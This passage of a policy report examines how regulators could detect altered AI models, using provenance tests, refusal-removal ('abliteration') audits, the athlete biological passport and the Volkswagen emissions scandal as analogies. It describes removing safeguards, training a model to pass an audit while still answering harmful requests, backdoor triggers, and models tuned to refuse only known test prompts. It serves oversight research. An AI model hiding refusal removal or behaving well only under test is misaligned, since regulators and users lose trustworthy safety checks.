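A dispute in South Korea illustrates the need for steps 2 and 5. In January 2026 the head of a rival company alleged that Upstage's model Solar Open 100B was derived from a Chinese one. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B in a government programme for models built from scratch. The evidence was that one type of parameter was 96.8% similar in the two models. Upstage replied that parameters of this type look alike in any two language models, and it disclosed its full training records at a public session. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accuser, who had gone public before making further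 checks, apologised the next day. A comparison with a few unrelated models would have shown whether 96.8% was unusual.

The centred signature works only if both models have the same number of blocks and the same value of d. The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. In one small experiment, Thakur and Khoury trained a network to hide its ancestry. The score fell to the threshold with only a 1.5% loss in performance, although pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. There are also few independent models to compare with. With n of them, the method guarantees only that an unrelated model has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of outscoring them all, or one in eight for the seven LLaMA-2 comparisons. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 suggests that a mistake is far less likely than that, but it is not a formal error rate.

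### Testing ancestry from the answers

If a company offers a model only through a website, an inspector can question it but cannot see its weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a principle that teachers use to detect copying in exams: shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers.

Their method starts by putting 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the original model. They keep a question if the model confidently chooses the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model does not tend to choose that answer too. The best 40 questions become the model's fingerprint. The inspector puts these to the suspect model, with the options in each of four orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. In one example, a model fine-tuned from the original chose the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an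 unrelated model did so on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs from 56 public models. The method identified 87.8% of related pairs when the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. They assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade the test, and they advise against basing enforcement on the score alone.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes closer to proving that one model derives from another. A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and models fine-tuned from it inherit this pattern. The developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and correlates these probabilities with the order in which the original model was trained on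 the texts. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance. The developer can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong.

The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough text they were clearly distinguishable from chance. Of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, all but six had p-values of at most about one in 100 million. Three of the exceptions were small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their general ability. The test also suggested that the documentation of one widely used research model lists the wrong training data.

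This test is hard to use mainly because it requires the original training data in the order it was used, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that a developer could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The test can also require extensive querying, up to five million tokens per model in the main experiments.

Tests that compare answers more loosely can make unrelated models look related if they were trained on the same data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 models rated most likely to come next after 250 prompts. Models that were trained on identical data but shared no weights had an average similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 between models and the parent models they were fine-tuned from. When Wu and colleagues looked for the parents of five models, the true parent was always among the two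 closest matches but came first only once. A regulator relying on such evidence could easily identify the wrong parent.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) criticises most existing tests for having no guaranteed error rate. Its method lists possible ancestors instead of naming one, and aims to include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. In a trial with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 names. Such a list would give an inspector a manageable number of originals to compare.

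### Ancestry and loss of safeguards

These provenance tests all establish where a model came from, but not whether anyone removed its safeguards. Two versions of LLaMA-2, one fine-tuned for medical notes and the other to answer questions about poisons, could both score above 0.99 on Thakur and Khoury's test. Developers of open-weight models usually permit fine-tuning, so descent from a known model is rarely an offence in itself.

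*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from the internal patterns that distinguish requests the model refuses from those it answers. The fingerprint survived ordinary fine-tuning and compression but was vulnerable to attacks that break the safeguards, so it is least dependable for the models that a ban on safeguard removal would cover.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tests for the removal directly ("abliterated" is hobbyists' slang for a model stripped of its refusals). The audit needs the weights of the suspect model and of a trusted original, and it combines two measurements. One is how differently the model reacts internally to harmful and harmless requests:

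ρ = (gap in the suspect model) / (gap in the original)

A ratio near 1 suggests that the refusals are intact, and a ratio near 0 that they are gone. The other measurement is how concentrated the weight change is in a single direction. Common removal tools make narrow changes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads its changes more widely. The concentration measure catches some removals that ρ misses, but it cannot distinguish removing refusals from strengthening them.

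Hurtado tried the audit on 57 public models without working refusals and on 37 harmless variants. It caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. On model families not used to set the threshold, it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 11%. Because most uploads are harmless, those error rates are much too high for a hub to delete models automatically. Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a review.

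The audit depends on comparing the uploaded model with the genuine original. If the uploader can choose the comparison model, they can pick one that hides the change. To prevent this, an inspector can check the comparison model against a file hash signed by the developer. Hurtado also showed, with one small model, that an owner who trains specifically against the audit can pass it while the model still answers harmful requests, so the audit is better suited to finding people who haven't tried to hide their changes.

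A positive result would not establish intent. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) presents a tool that looks for such side effects by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but this cannot show what the person who made the change intended.

### Who holds the evidence

If a model is on a public hub, a regulator can download both the original and the altered version, prove within minutes that the model was modified, and then send both versions the same harmful requests to see what changed. If a company keeps the altered weights on its own servers, the regulator has to rely on the company's answers or get a legal order for the files.

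Even the complete and correct DNA of a child and both parents may not show whether anyone edited the child's genome. The missing evidence is in the clinic's records and the memories of its staff.

Police could usually prove that someone had privately altered a model by seizing a laptop with the weights on it, but they would first need a reason to seize the laptop.

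## Comparing an athlete with their own record

The body makes EPO naturally, so laboratories that test for the hormone have the same difficulty as geneticists looking for a small edit. Since 2009 anti-doping bodies have also looked for EPO's effects on the blood. The athlete biological passport records an athlete's blood or urine values over months and years, and experts investigate when a new value is unlikely for that athlete.

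### Why sport began to look for effects

Drug tests date from the 1960s and work well for stimulants and other substances that the body does not produce. *The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011) explains why the tests work less well for synthetic hormones. By 2011 there were six licensed versions of EPO and more than 90 copies in countries with weak drug regulation, and illegal laboratories were making other versions to evade the tests. Anti-doping scientists needed a new test for almost every product. But all the products are meant to increase the blood's supply of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, so measuring haemoglobin can reveal the use of a drug that testers have never seen before.

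The effects of EPO also last longer than the drug, because red cells live for about 120 days. In *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers weekly EPO injections. The standard urine test caught 95% to 100% of samples from three to six days after an injection, but only 29% after 11 days and none after 13. Some athletes instead store their own blood and reinfuse it later. Anti-doping bodies had no direct test for this in 2023, according to Krumm, Saugy and colleagues in *Indirect biomarkers of blood doping*.

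In the mid-1990s some sports federations set upper limits on haemoglobin and temporarily suspended athletes who exceeded them. An athlete with naturally high haemoglobin may exceed such a limit without doping, while one with low haemoglobin can dope up to it. The International Olympic Committee had a similar problem with steroids. In 1983 it began to treat a ratio of testosterone to a related hormone above 6 as a sign of doping, but scientists found a few years later that some people have a high ratio naturally. Cycling's governing body, the UCI, introduced the first athlete passport, which compares an athlete's results with their own earlier ones, in 2008. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) published guidelines for other sports the next year.

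### What the passport measures

The passport has three modules. The blood module looks for EPO and transfusions, the steroid module for steroids and swapped samples, and the newest, the endocrine module, for growth hormone, as ITA's *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) summarises. (The ITA is the International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many sports.)

The blood module relies mainly on two markers. One is the haemoglobin concentration H, in grams per litre. The other, the OFF-score, combines H with R, the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, meaning cells newly released from the bone marrow:

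OFF-score = H − 60√R

Suppose an athlete normally has H = 150 and R = 1, which gives a score of 90. EPO makes the marrow release more young cells, so R rises at first. When the athlete stops injecting, the body has more red cells than it needs, so it makes fewer new ones. If H is then 158 and R is 0.4, the score is about 120. A high score can therefore reveal a course of EPO after the drug has left the body.

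Haemoglobin concentration also depends on how much fluid is in the blood, so athletes must wait after exercise and sit upright for ten minutes before giving blood. In April 2026 WADA cut the wait from two hours to one, as NADA's *Waiting period for blood samples reduced to 60 minutes* (2026) announced for German athletes. High altitude stimulates red cell production, so athletes must also report any time at altitude in the previous four weeks, which is now up from two, according to WADA's *Summary of Major Changes from the 2023 ISTI to the 2026 ISTI*.

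### How the expected range narrows

Masillo, Vyltanioti and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Computation of Copula-based Multivariate Models with an Application to Doping Detection*, set out the statistical model behind the passport. It treats each marker separately. An athlete's readings vary around a personal average μ with standard deviation σ, and these personal averages vary around a population average m₀ with standard deviation τ:

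reading ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

μ ~ Normal(m₀, τ²)

Before the first sample, the model knows only the population figures. After n samples with an average of ȳ, Bayes' rule gives a new centre mₙ and standard deviation sₙ for the next reading:

mₙ = (σ²m₀ + nτ²ȳ) / (σ² + nτ²)

sₙ² = σ² + σ²τ² / (σ² + nτ²)

The athlete's own average counts for more as n grows. If the athlete is not doping, 99% of readings should fall within mₙ ± 2.58sₙ. For simplicity, these formulas treat σ as known, but the real model estimates it too. The population figures can also depend on sex, age, ethnic origin, altitude and sport.

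As an example, take m₀ = 148 g/L, τ = 8 and σ = 5, and an athlete whose haemoglobin readings average 136:

| Earlier samples | Centre | 99% range | Is a new reading of 155 flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 124–172 | No |
| 1 | 139 | 122–156 | No |
| 4 | 137 | 123–151 | Yes |
| 8 | 137 | 123–150 | Yes |

Sottas and colleagues show a similar narrowing in the real case of a professional cyclist, whose limits went from 124–172 to 121–150 after nine tests. Several results were abnormal, and the rider was later convicted of using a long-acting form of EPO.

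In the example, the range narrows mostly over the first few samples. It stays at least 26 g/L wide however many more the athlete gives, because a healthy person's readings vary from day to day. The athlete could raise their average from 136 to 148 g/L, an increase of 9%, and most of their readings would still be within the range.

### From a flag to a charge

Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, the software flags a haemoglobin concentration or OFF-score outside the athlete's 99% range. It also checks the last five values together against a stricter 99.9% limit, since a series can be odd even if each value is acceptable. A flag alone is not a violation. The review has four stages:

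1. The unit that manages the athlete's passport sends it to an expert, who does not know whose it is and should report within seven days.
2. If the expert thinks doping is likely, two more experts join the review. The case continues only if all three agree.
3. The unit assembles the supporting documents, and the experts decide whether these change their opinion.
4. The athlete can offer an explanation. If the experts still agree that doping is highly likely, the anti-doping organisation brings a charge.

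The World Athletics Disciplinary Tribunal's *Decision of the Disciplinary Tribunal* (2026) describes a case that went through the whole process. Testers took 17 blood samples from the Kenyan distance runner Hillary Chepkwony between September 2022 and January 2025. Two samples from August 2024 had normal haemoglobin but very few reticulocytes, and one of them also had an abnormal OFF-score. The three experts thought this fitted a course of EPO that had begun a few weeks earlier. Chepkwony denied doping and argued that the samples were unreliable, partly because one had spent 16.5 hours below 2°C in transit. The tribunal rejected this and imposed a four-year ban in May 2026, more than 20 months after the abnormal samples, although no laboratory result in the case had identified a drug. Other athletes have challenged such indirect evidence in court.

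### What the trials found

In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) tested the passport by injecting ten volunteers with EPO twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The total amount of haemoglobin in their bodies rose by 10%, roughly the effect of reinfusing two bags of blood. The passport software flagged none of them while they were receiving the drug.

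In a larger trial, Heuberger and colleagues randomly assigned 48 trained male cyclists to weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. The doses averaged about 6,000 units and were meant to raise haemoglobin concentration by 10% to 15%. The researchers did not have access to WADA's software, so they approximated it in Excel with 99.7% ranges. Two evaluators from a working passport unit then judged 47 profiles without knowing who had received EPO. Each identified 21 of the 23 treated cyclists, a sensitivity of 91.3%. One evaluator cleared all 24 cyclists in the placebo group and the other cleared 23. The two urine tests had sensitivities of 63.8% and 58.6%.

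*EPO and the athlete biological passport* (2022) reports a trial of larger and then smaller EPO doses in the same 12 recreational athletes. The athletes received eight injections of 40 units per kilogram of body weight over 20 days. After a ten-day break, they had six small injections of 900 units over 13 days. The passport flagged 49% of samples from the first phase and the break, and 24% from the second phase and the weeks after it. It flagged only one sample from the placebo group.

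| Trial | EPO doses | What counted as detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenden and colleagues | Small, twice a week | A flag from the passport software | 0 of 10 people |
| Heuberger and colleagues | About 6,000 units a week | An evaluator calling the profile "suspicious" or "positive" | 21 of 23 people |
| *EPO and the athlete biological passport*, first phase | 40 units per kg, eight times | A flag on a single sample | 49% of samples |
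| *EPO and the athlete biological passport*, second phase | 900 units, six times | A flag on a single sample | 24% of samples |

The size of the dose explains only part of the variation. Heuberger and colleagues note that an earlier trial that produced no flags, apparently Ashenden's, built up to a weekly dose similar to theirs. But that trial used a wider 99.9% range and relied on software alone. A human evaluator can notice a pattern across several markers even if each value is within its limits. The evaluators in Heuberger's trial also had a baseline sample from before the injections and regular samples during them. Testers outside a trial do not know when an athlete began doping, and may have no clean baseline if the athlete was already doping on joining the programme.

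The 91.3% also depends on counting "suspicious" profiles as caught. The evaluators called only 14 and 15 of the treated cyclists "positive", which would give sensitivities of 61% and 65%. The passport figure is also hard to compare with the urine figures because it is a share of people, each judged on a series of blood samples, whereas the urine figures are shares of individual samples. A urine programme that tested the same cyclist several times would catch more than 64% of users if it tested on the right days, but far fewer if it always tested two weeks too late.

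The lower figures from the 2022 trial are also shares of samples, so they do not mean that the passport missed half the athletes. An athlete who gives several samples has several chances of being flagged, and one flag is enough to start a review. The 24% also does not isolate the effect of small doses, because the same people had received larger doses only ten days earlier, which may have caused some of the later flags.

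### How many flags are false?

A 99% range will flag about one in every hundred innocent readings. As with altered models on a hub, the proportion of false flags depends on how common violations are. Let p be the share of athletes who dope, s the test's sensitivity and c its specificity. The share of flags that are correct is then

sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

Suppose an organisation tests 1,000 athletes with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity:

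| Share doping | Athletes doping | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | About 10 | 34% |

The true share of athletes who dope is uncertain, so an anti-doping body cannot tell exactly which row is closer to its own situation.

This calculation also shows why "99% specificity" does not mean that a flagged athlete is 99% likely to have doped. *Athlete biological passport*, a review of the method, reproduces a scale on which a result of 99.8% to 99.9% is "practically proved doping". If these percentages come from the model described above, they measure how unusual the value is for a healthy athlete who is not doping. Calculating the probability of doping also requires estimates of how common doping is and how likely it is to produce such a value.

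Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If readings are independent, an innocent athlete with 20 samples has an 18% chance of at least one flag on a given marker (1 − 0.99²⁰), and one with 43 samples has a 35% chance. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* argues for the innocence of a banned athlete with 43 valid samples, two of which had haemoglobin values outside the athlete's own limits. One of the two followed a legal blood donation. The passport exists to catch changes within the normal range for the population, so the paper's point that none of the values fell outside that range is weak. The number of samples is a better reason for caution about a single flag.

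WADA and its partners collect more than 30,000 blood samples a year, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. Even if nobody doped, a 99% range for one marker would flag about 300 of these samples. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports that the passport had led to just over 180 rule violations by 2022, so reviewers must be dismissing the great majority of flags or leaving them unresolved.

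Expert review can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If the experts in the 1% example kept four of the five true flags and dismissed nine of the ten false ones, 80% of the remaining flags would be correct. We don't know whether experts do this well. One of Heuberger's evaluators made no false accusations among 24 placebo profiles, but with so few profiles the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. The experts see the same blood values as the software, so an unusual but innocent pattern could mislead both. They need other information to rule out innocent causes, so collectors ask about altitude, heat and recent medical procedures. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of such causes, nevertheless judges the passport "rather robust".

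### Using flags to decide whom to test

An anti-doping body can tolerate more false alarms if a flag leads only to another test. Anti-doping bodies often use the passport this way, since it can indicate when a urine test is most likely to find the drug. In Heuberger's trial, the main urine test wrongly flagged seven placebo samples, but a repeat analysis cleared all seven.

Cycling relied heavily on this approach in 2026. ITA (2026) used passport data, including the endocrine module, to help plan its tests for the Tour de France, and carried out more than 360 tests on expected participants in the month before the race. On 20 July it took passport blood samples from every rider still competing, according to SuperSport's *All Tour de France riders drug tested says anti doping body* (2026). The day before, its testers woke two leading riders at 2 a.m., which several riders called inhumane. BikeRadar's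 *UCI defends nighttime anti-doping tests at Tour de France* reports that a Paris judge had authorised the night tests, and quotes a team manager who considers night testing an effective way to prevent riders from taking small doses. The UCI called night testing an exceptional measure, and its president defended it again in December (Challis, 2026, *UCI President David Lappartient affirms role of night-time testing*).

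Better statistics might reduce both missed cases and false alarms. The present model checks haemoglobin and the OFF-score separately, although the OFF-score is partly calculated from haemoglobin. A combination of values can be unusual even when each is normal, so Masillo and colleagues model the two together. Two ways of fitting their joint model on 223 samples from 23 elite athletes gave consistent classifications. Eleftheriou, Piper and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for steroids in urine. Neither method is yet part of the official rules.

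Researchers are also looking for new kinds of data. Krumm and colleagues review 63 studies of possible blood markers, including gene activity in young red cells and proteins on their surface. Some respond more strongly to EPO than the current markers do, but altitude and training also affect some of them. The ITA is studying whether riders' power output over time could help it choose whom to test.

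### What a passport for AI models would need

A regulator could try to monitor an AI model in the same way, by recording how it behaves at release and looking for later changes. The passport works in sport because four conditions hold:

- **A known owner.** Every sample belongs to a named athlete, who answers for the result.
- **A baseline.** Earlier samples show what is normal for that athlete.
- **Repeated access.** Testers can take new samples at times they choose.
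- **A duty to submit.** Athletes must say where testers can find them, and three failures within 12 months, such as missed tests, count as a violation.

An AI model that a company runs on its own servers could meet all four conditions. The company is the known owner, and a law or licence could require it to allow tests. The regulator could record a baseline before release by sending the model a large set of harmful requests and measuring how many it refuses. The regulator could repeat the test at any time through an ordinary customer account, so the company would not know which requests came from it.

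Measurements of a model would be much more precise than blood tests. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the requests in a large secret collection, and the regulator picks 500 of them at random for each test. If the model has not changed, the measured rate will be between about 96.4% and 99.6% in 99% of tests. A fall to 90% would be obvious. The regulator could then repeat the test with thousands more requests the same afternoon, whereas it can take only a limited amount of blood from an athlete.

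The main difficulty would be explaining a change once the regulator had found it. Companies update their models for ordinary reasons, and even a harmless update can weaken refusals. The company would need to declare each update, much as athletes declare time at altitude, and the regulator would check it before recording a new baseline. Comparing every version with the first one as well as the latest would help the regulator prevent a gradual decline, in which each update lowers the refusal rate slightly and becomes the next baseline. The passport could still miss a model that drops its safeguards only in response to a secret phrase.

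The same system could cover the versions that customers fine-tune through a company's service. The company knows which account ordered each version and can test it against the original before the customer uses it. The false-alarm calculation would apply again because there would be thousands of versions and few deliberate violations, so the company should look more closely at a flagged version's training data before suspending the account.

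An open-weight model on a public hub meets some of the conditions. Inspectors can access every published version, and the hub could require testing before publication, but the uploader may be anonymous.

A private copy meets none of the conditions. The regulator does not know that the copy exists or who has it, and cannot query it. The original weights are public, but they do not provide a history of the copy, and an inspector can compare them with the copy only after obtaining it. A law could require everyone who downloads a model to register it and submit it for testing, but the regulator would still have no list of holders to check for people who had not complied. Someone who registered could also keep an unaltered copy and submit it in place of the altered one.

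## Testing engines and models in conditions they cannot recognise

Submitting an unaltered model in place of an altered one requires two copies, but Volkswagen cheated emissions tests with only one version of each car. Its software turned the emission controls fully on during the official test and turned them down afterwards. Researchers found the difference by measuring the same cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

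### How the software recognised the test

In an official emissions test, a car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, called a drive cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust. Regulators publish the cycle so that every manufacturer faces the same test. Because the cycle was public, Volkswagen's engineers could program its pattern into their software.

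According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers started designing a diesel engine in 2006 for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to asthma and other lung diseases. They realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they decided to cheat. Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. If these matched a test, the car met the NOx limit. Otherwise it ran with weaker controls and emitted up to 40 times the limit.

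Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after detecting a test. They also improved the detection by having the software check the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars through an update that it presented to regulators and customers as an improvement.

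### The West Virginia road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It commissioned tests from West Virginia University. The project was worth about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three used cars, which they called A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with high emissions, A and B, as Volkswagens. The researchers fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of instruments that samples the exhaust while the car is moving. They drove up to five routes in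 California, repeating most of them with a different driver. For each route they calculated how far the car was from the legal limit:

deviation ratio = (grams of NOx ÷ kilometres driven) ÷ limit

California's regulator also tested A and B on the standard cycle in its own laboratory. The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre, and the average results, in the same units, were:

| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
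|---|---|---|---|
| Standard laboratory cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Rural hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens easily passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

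The design ruled out several innocent explanations. The researchers compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's own while B was on the rollers, and the NOx readings differed by less than 20%. None of the cars showed a fault code, and A and B passed the laboratory test, so their controls could work. Engines pollute most when cold, and only the laboratory cycle included a cold start, so the road figures should have been lower. Diesel cars also burn soot off their particle filters from time to time, which adds NOx. When A did this during a run, it emitted 19% to 97% more NOx than on its other runs, far too little to explain a fifteenfold excess. Vehicle C stayed close to the limit everywhere except in the hills, so at least one diesel could cope with ordinary driving.

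Thompson and colleagues found a large gap between laboratory and road results, but they did not establish its cause or allege cheating. They suggested that B might have too small a catalyst, or might be saving the fluid it used to clean its exhaust. They confined their conclusions to the three cars.

### From an anomaly to an admission

The ICCT gave the results to the Environmental Protection Agency and California's regulator, and alerted Volkswagen. The regulators then tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months using data and presentations to blame innocent technical problems. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, that the cars had a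 second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) puts the worldwide total at nearly 11 million. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in separate civil resolutions. Earlier settlements over the cars had come to $15.7 billion. Volkswagen also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years and to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

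Europe had evidence of a similar gap before the West Virginia tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had been finding excess NOx from diesel cars since 2012. Road measurements are of limited use if authorities cannot or will not act on them, and the Centre blames weak enforcement as well as weak test procedures.

### Testing on the road and after sale

The European Union now requires an on-road test with portable equipment as well as a laboratory test before a new type of car goes on sale. Traffic, hills and weather vary between drives, so a manufacturer cannot program a car to recognise the on-road test by a fixed pattern. The first on-road NOx limit was 168 milligrams per kilometre, about twice the laboratory limit of 80. The European Court of Auditors found that emissions fell significantly but could have fallen further under the originally proposed limit of 128.

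An on-road limit also gives the regulator less to prove, because a high result on the road can now be enough to establish a violation. When the limit applied only in the laboratory, high emissions on the road were not in themselves a violation, and the regulator had to show that the car contained a defeat device.

Regulators also test cars that are already in use, because a manufacturer can take special care over a car it submits for approval but not over every car it sells. EU member states must carry out a minimum number of independent tests each year. Sampling from the market alone would not have caught Volkswagen, since A and B were ordinary used cars and still passed the laboratory cycle, so the regulator has to change the test as well as choose the car. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote to tell all manufacturers it was adding evaluations designed to look for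 defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

### Measuring passing cars

Portable equipment takes time to install, so it can cover only a small number of cars. Remote sensing measures cars as they drive past. A device beside or above the road shines light through the exhaust plume and measures how much of it the gases absorb at particular wavelengths. It compares the NOx with the carbon dioxide because the carbon dioxide shows how much fuel the engine burned. A camera reads the number plate, and the vehicle register supplies the model and emission standard. ICCT's *Real-world vehicle emissions in four major Scottish cities* describes a programme that collected about 1.4 million measurements in three years.

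A remote sensor measures a car's emissions only for a moment, and a clean car may emit more than usual while accelerating. Remote sensing is therefore better for comparing car models, or choosing cars to inspect, than for proving that a particular owner committed a violation.

The instruments also have difficulty with very clean cars. Yang, Rushton and Tate, in *Detected or not?*, analysed 359,502 measurements from six European campaigns. They used electric cars, which have no exhaust, to estimate the random noise in the readings. A common rule sets the limit of detection at three standard deviations of this noise:

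limit of detection = 3 × standard deviation of readings from cars with no emissions

Emissions from the newest diesels in good working order were at the detection limit of one of the main remote-sensing devices. Cars with failed or disabled emission controls emit so much more that a sensor can still pick them out. The European Commission has proposed that every member state use remote sensing to screen at least 30% of its registered vehicles, followed by roadside inspections.

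### How far emissions fell

Cars approved under the on-road rules are much cleaner than earlier ones. Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) followed vehicles on Slovenian roads in 2011, 2017 and 2023 and sampled the air behind them for *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*. Diesel cars covered by the rules emitted 86% less NOx per kilogram of fuel than those approved to the previous standard. For most standards, cars emitted similar amounts in each campaign, so the difference is probably not just due to the cleaner cars being newer. TU Dresden (2025) used remote sensing from across Europe and also concluded that on-road testing finally brought diesel NOx emissions under control. Earlier, emissions had sometimes risen from one generation of diesel cars to the next, even as legal limits became stricter.

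Some of the first cars covered by the new rules did less well. According to GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show*, most of those measured in Edinburgh and Glasgow in October 2021 were still over-emitting, and the results varied widely between vehicle families.

Total pollution has fallen more slowly because people keep their cars for many years. Median emissions from all diesel cars in the Slovenian study were 15.4 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel in 2011, 12.6 in 2017 and 8.9 in 2023. Manufacturers recalled more than ten million cars of various brands, but the Court of Auditors reports that this had little effect on NOx, based on the limited data available. The ICCT estimated in 2025 that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions were still in use in the EU and the UK. It considers a defeat device almost certain in 11 million of these, from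 many manufacturers.

### What the courts require as proof

These estimates are based on inferring a defeat device from high emissions, and courts disagree about whether high emissions are sufficient evidence. Many of the disputed cars reduce their emission controls under certain conditions, such as cold weather, that are common on the road but absent from the laboratory. They do this without detecting whether a test is under way, and manufacturers have argued that it protects the engine.

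EU courts have taken a strict view of such software. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) concerned two Volkswagens with a "temperature window". This software weakens one of the NOx controls below about 10°C, according to The Brussels Times' *Dieselgate*. One of the cars had received it in an update. The court ruled that a manufacturer is liable for an unlawful device whether it installed the device at the factory or later, even if the national authority approved it. National courts may cap compensation at 15% of the car's price if that is adequate for the loss.

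The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) took a narrower view in England. The case involved about 1.6 million claimants, and the court examined 20 sample vehicles from five manufacturers, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The judge held that a defeat device must sense the test and have the purpose of making the controls work better during it, so weaker controls on the road were not enough. She rejected most of the allegations but found against one Mercedes device and one strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), point out that she chose not to follow several EU rulings. The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the ban, as she also concluded that a broader definition would have revealed unlawful devices in cars from every lead manufacturer.

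The judge also thought that analysing a car's software on paper would usually not prove that it weakened the controls, and that none of the experts' ways of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. The next trial, on remedies, was due to start in October 2026. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has told a London court that its customers suffered no losses.

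### Applying the lessons to AI models

If a regulator always measures a model's refusals with the same published list of harmful requests, a provider can train the model to refuse those requests and little else. The regulator should therefore keep its requests secret, replace them regularly, and vary their wording, language and length.

Varying the test works well against an engine or model that is clean or safe only during tests. Volkswagen's cars ran dirty except during the official cycle, so almost any departure from it would expose them. Varied requests would probably not expose Qi and colleagues' model, which was safe unless a request contained the secret phrase.

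The regulator should also get the model from the same place its users do. It can download a published open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where the publisher cannot see the test or replace the files. A company that runs its own model can submit one version for approval and serve another, deliberately or through a later update. The regulator can check for this by sending the same requests to both versions, using ordinary customer accounts for the live service. A provenance test could help show whether the two versions are related. Some customers might also agree to send test requests from their own accounts, as car owners might lend their cars for testing.

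Differences between conditions need a control, because a reworded request may be harder for any model to recognise as harmful. Suppose the regulator has the original model and a suspect version of it. It can measure how much further the suspect's refusal rate falls when the requests change from a standard list to more natural conversations:

excess fall = (suspect on standard − suspect on natural) − (original on standard − original on natural)

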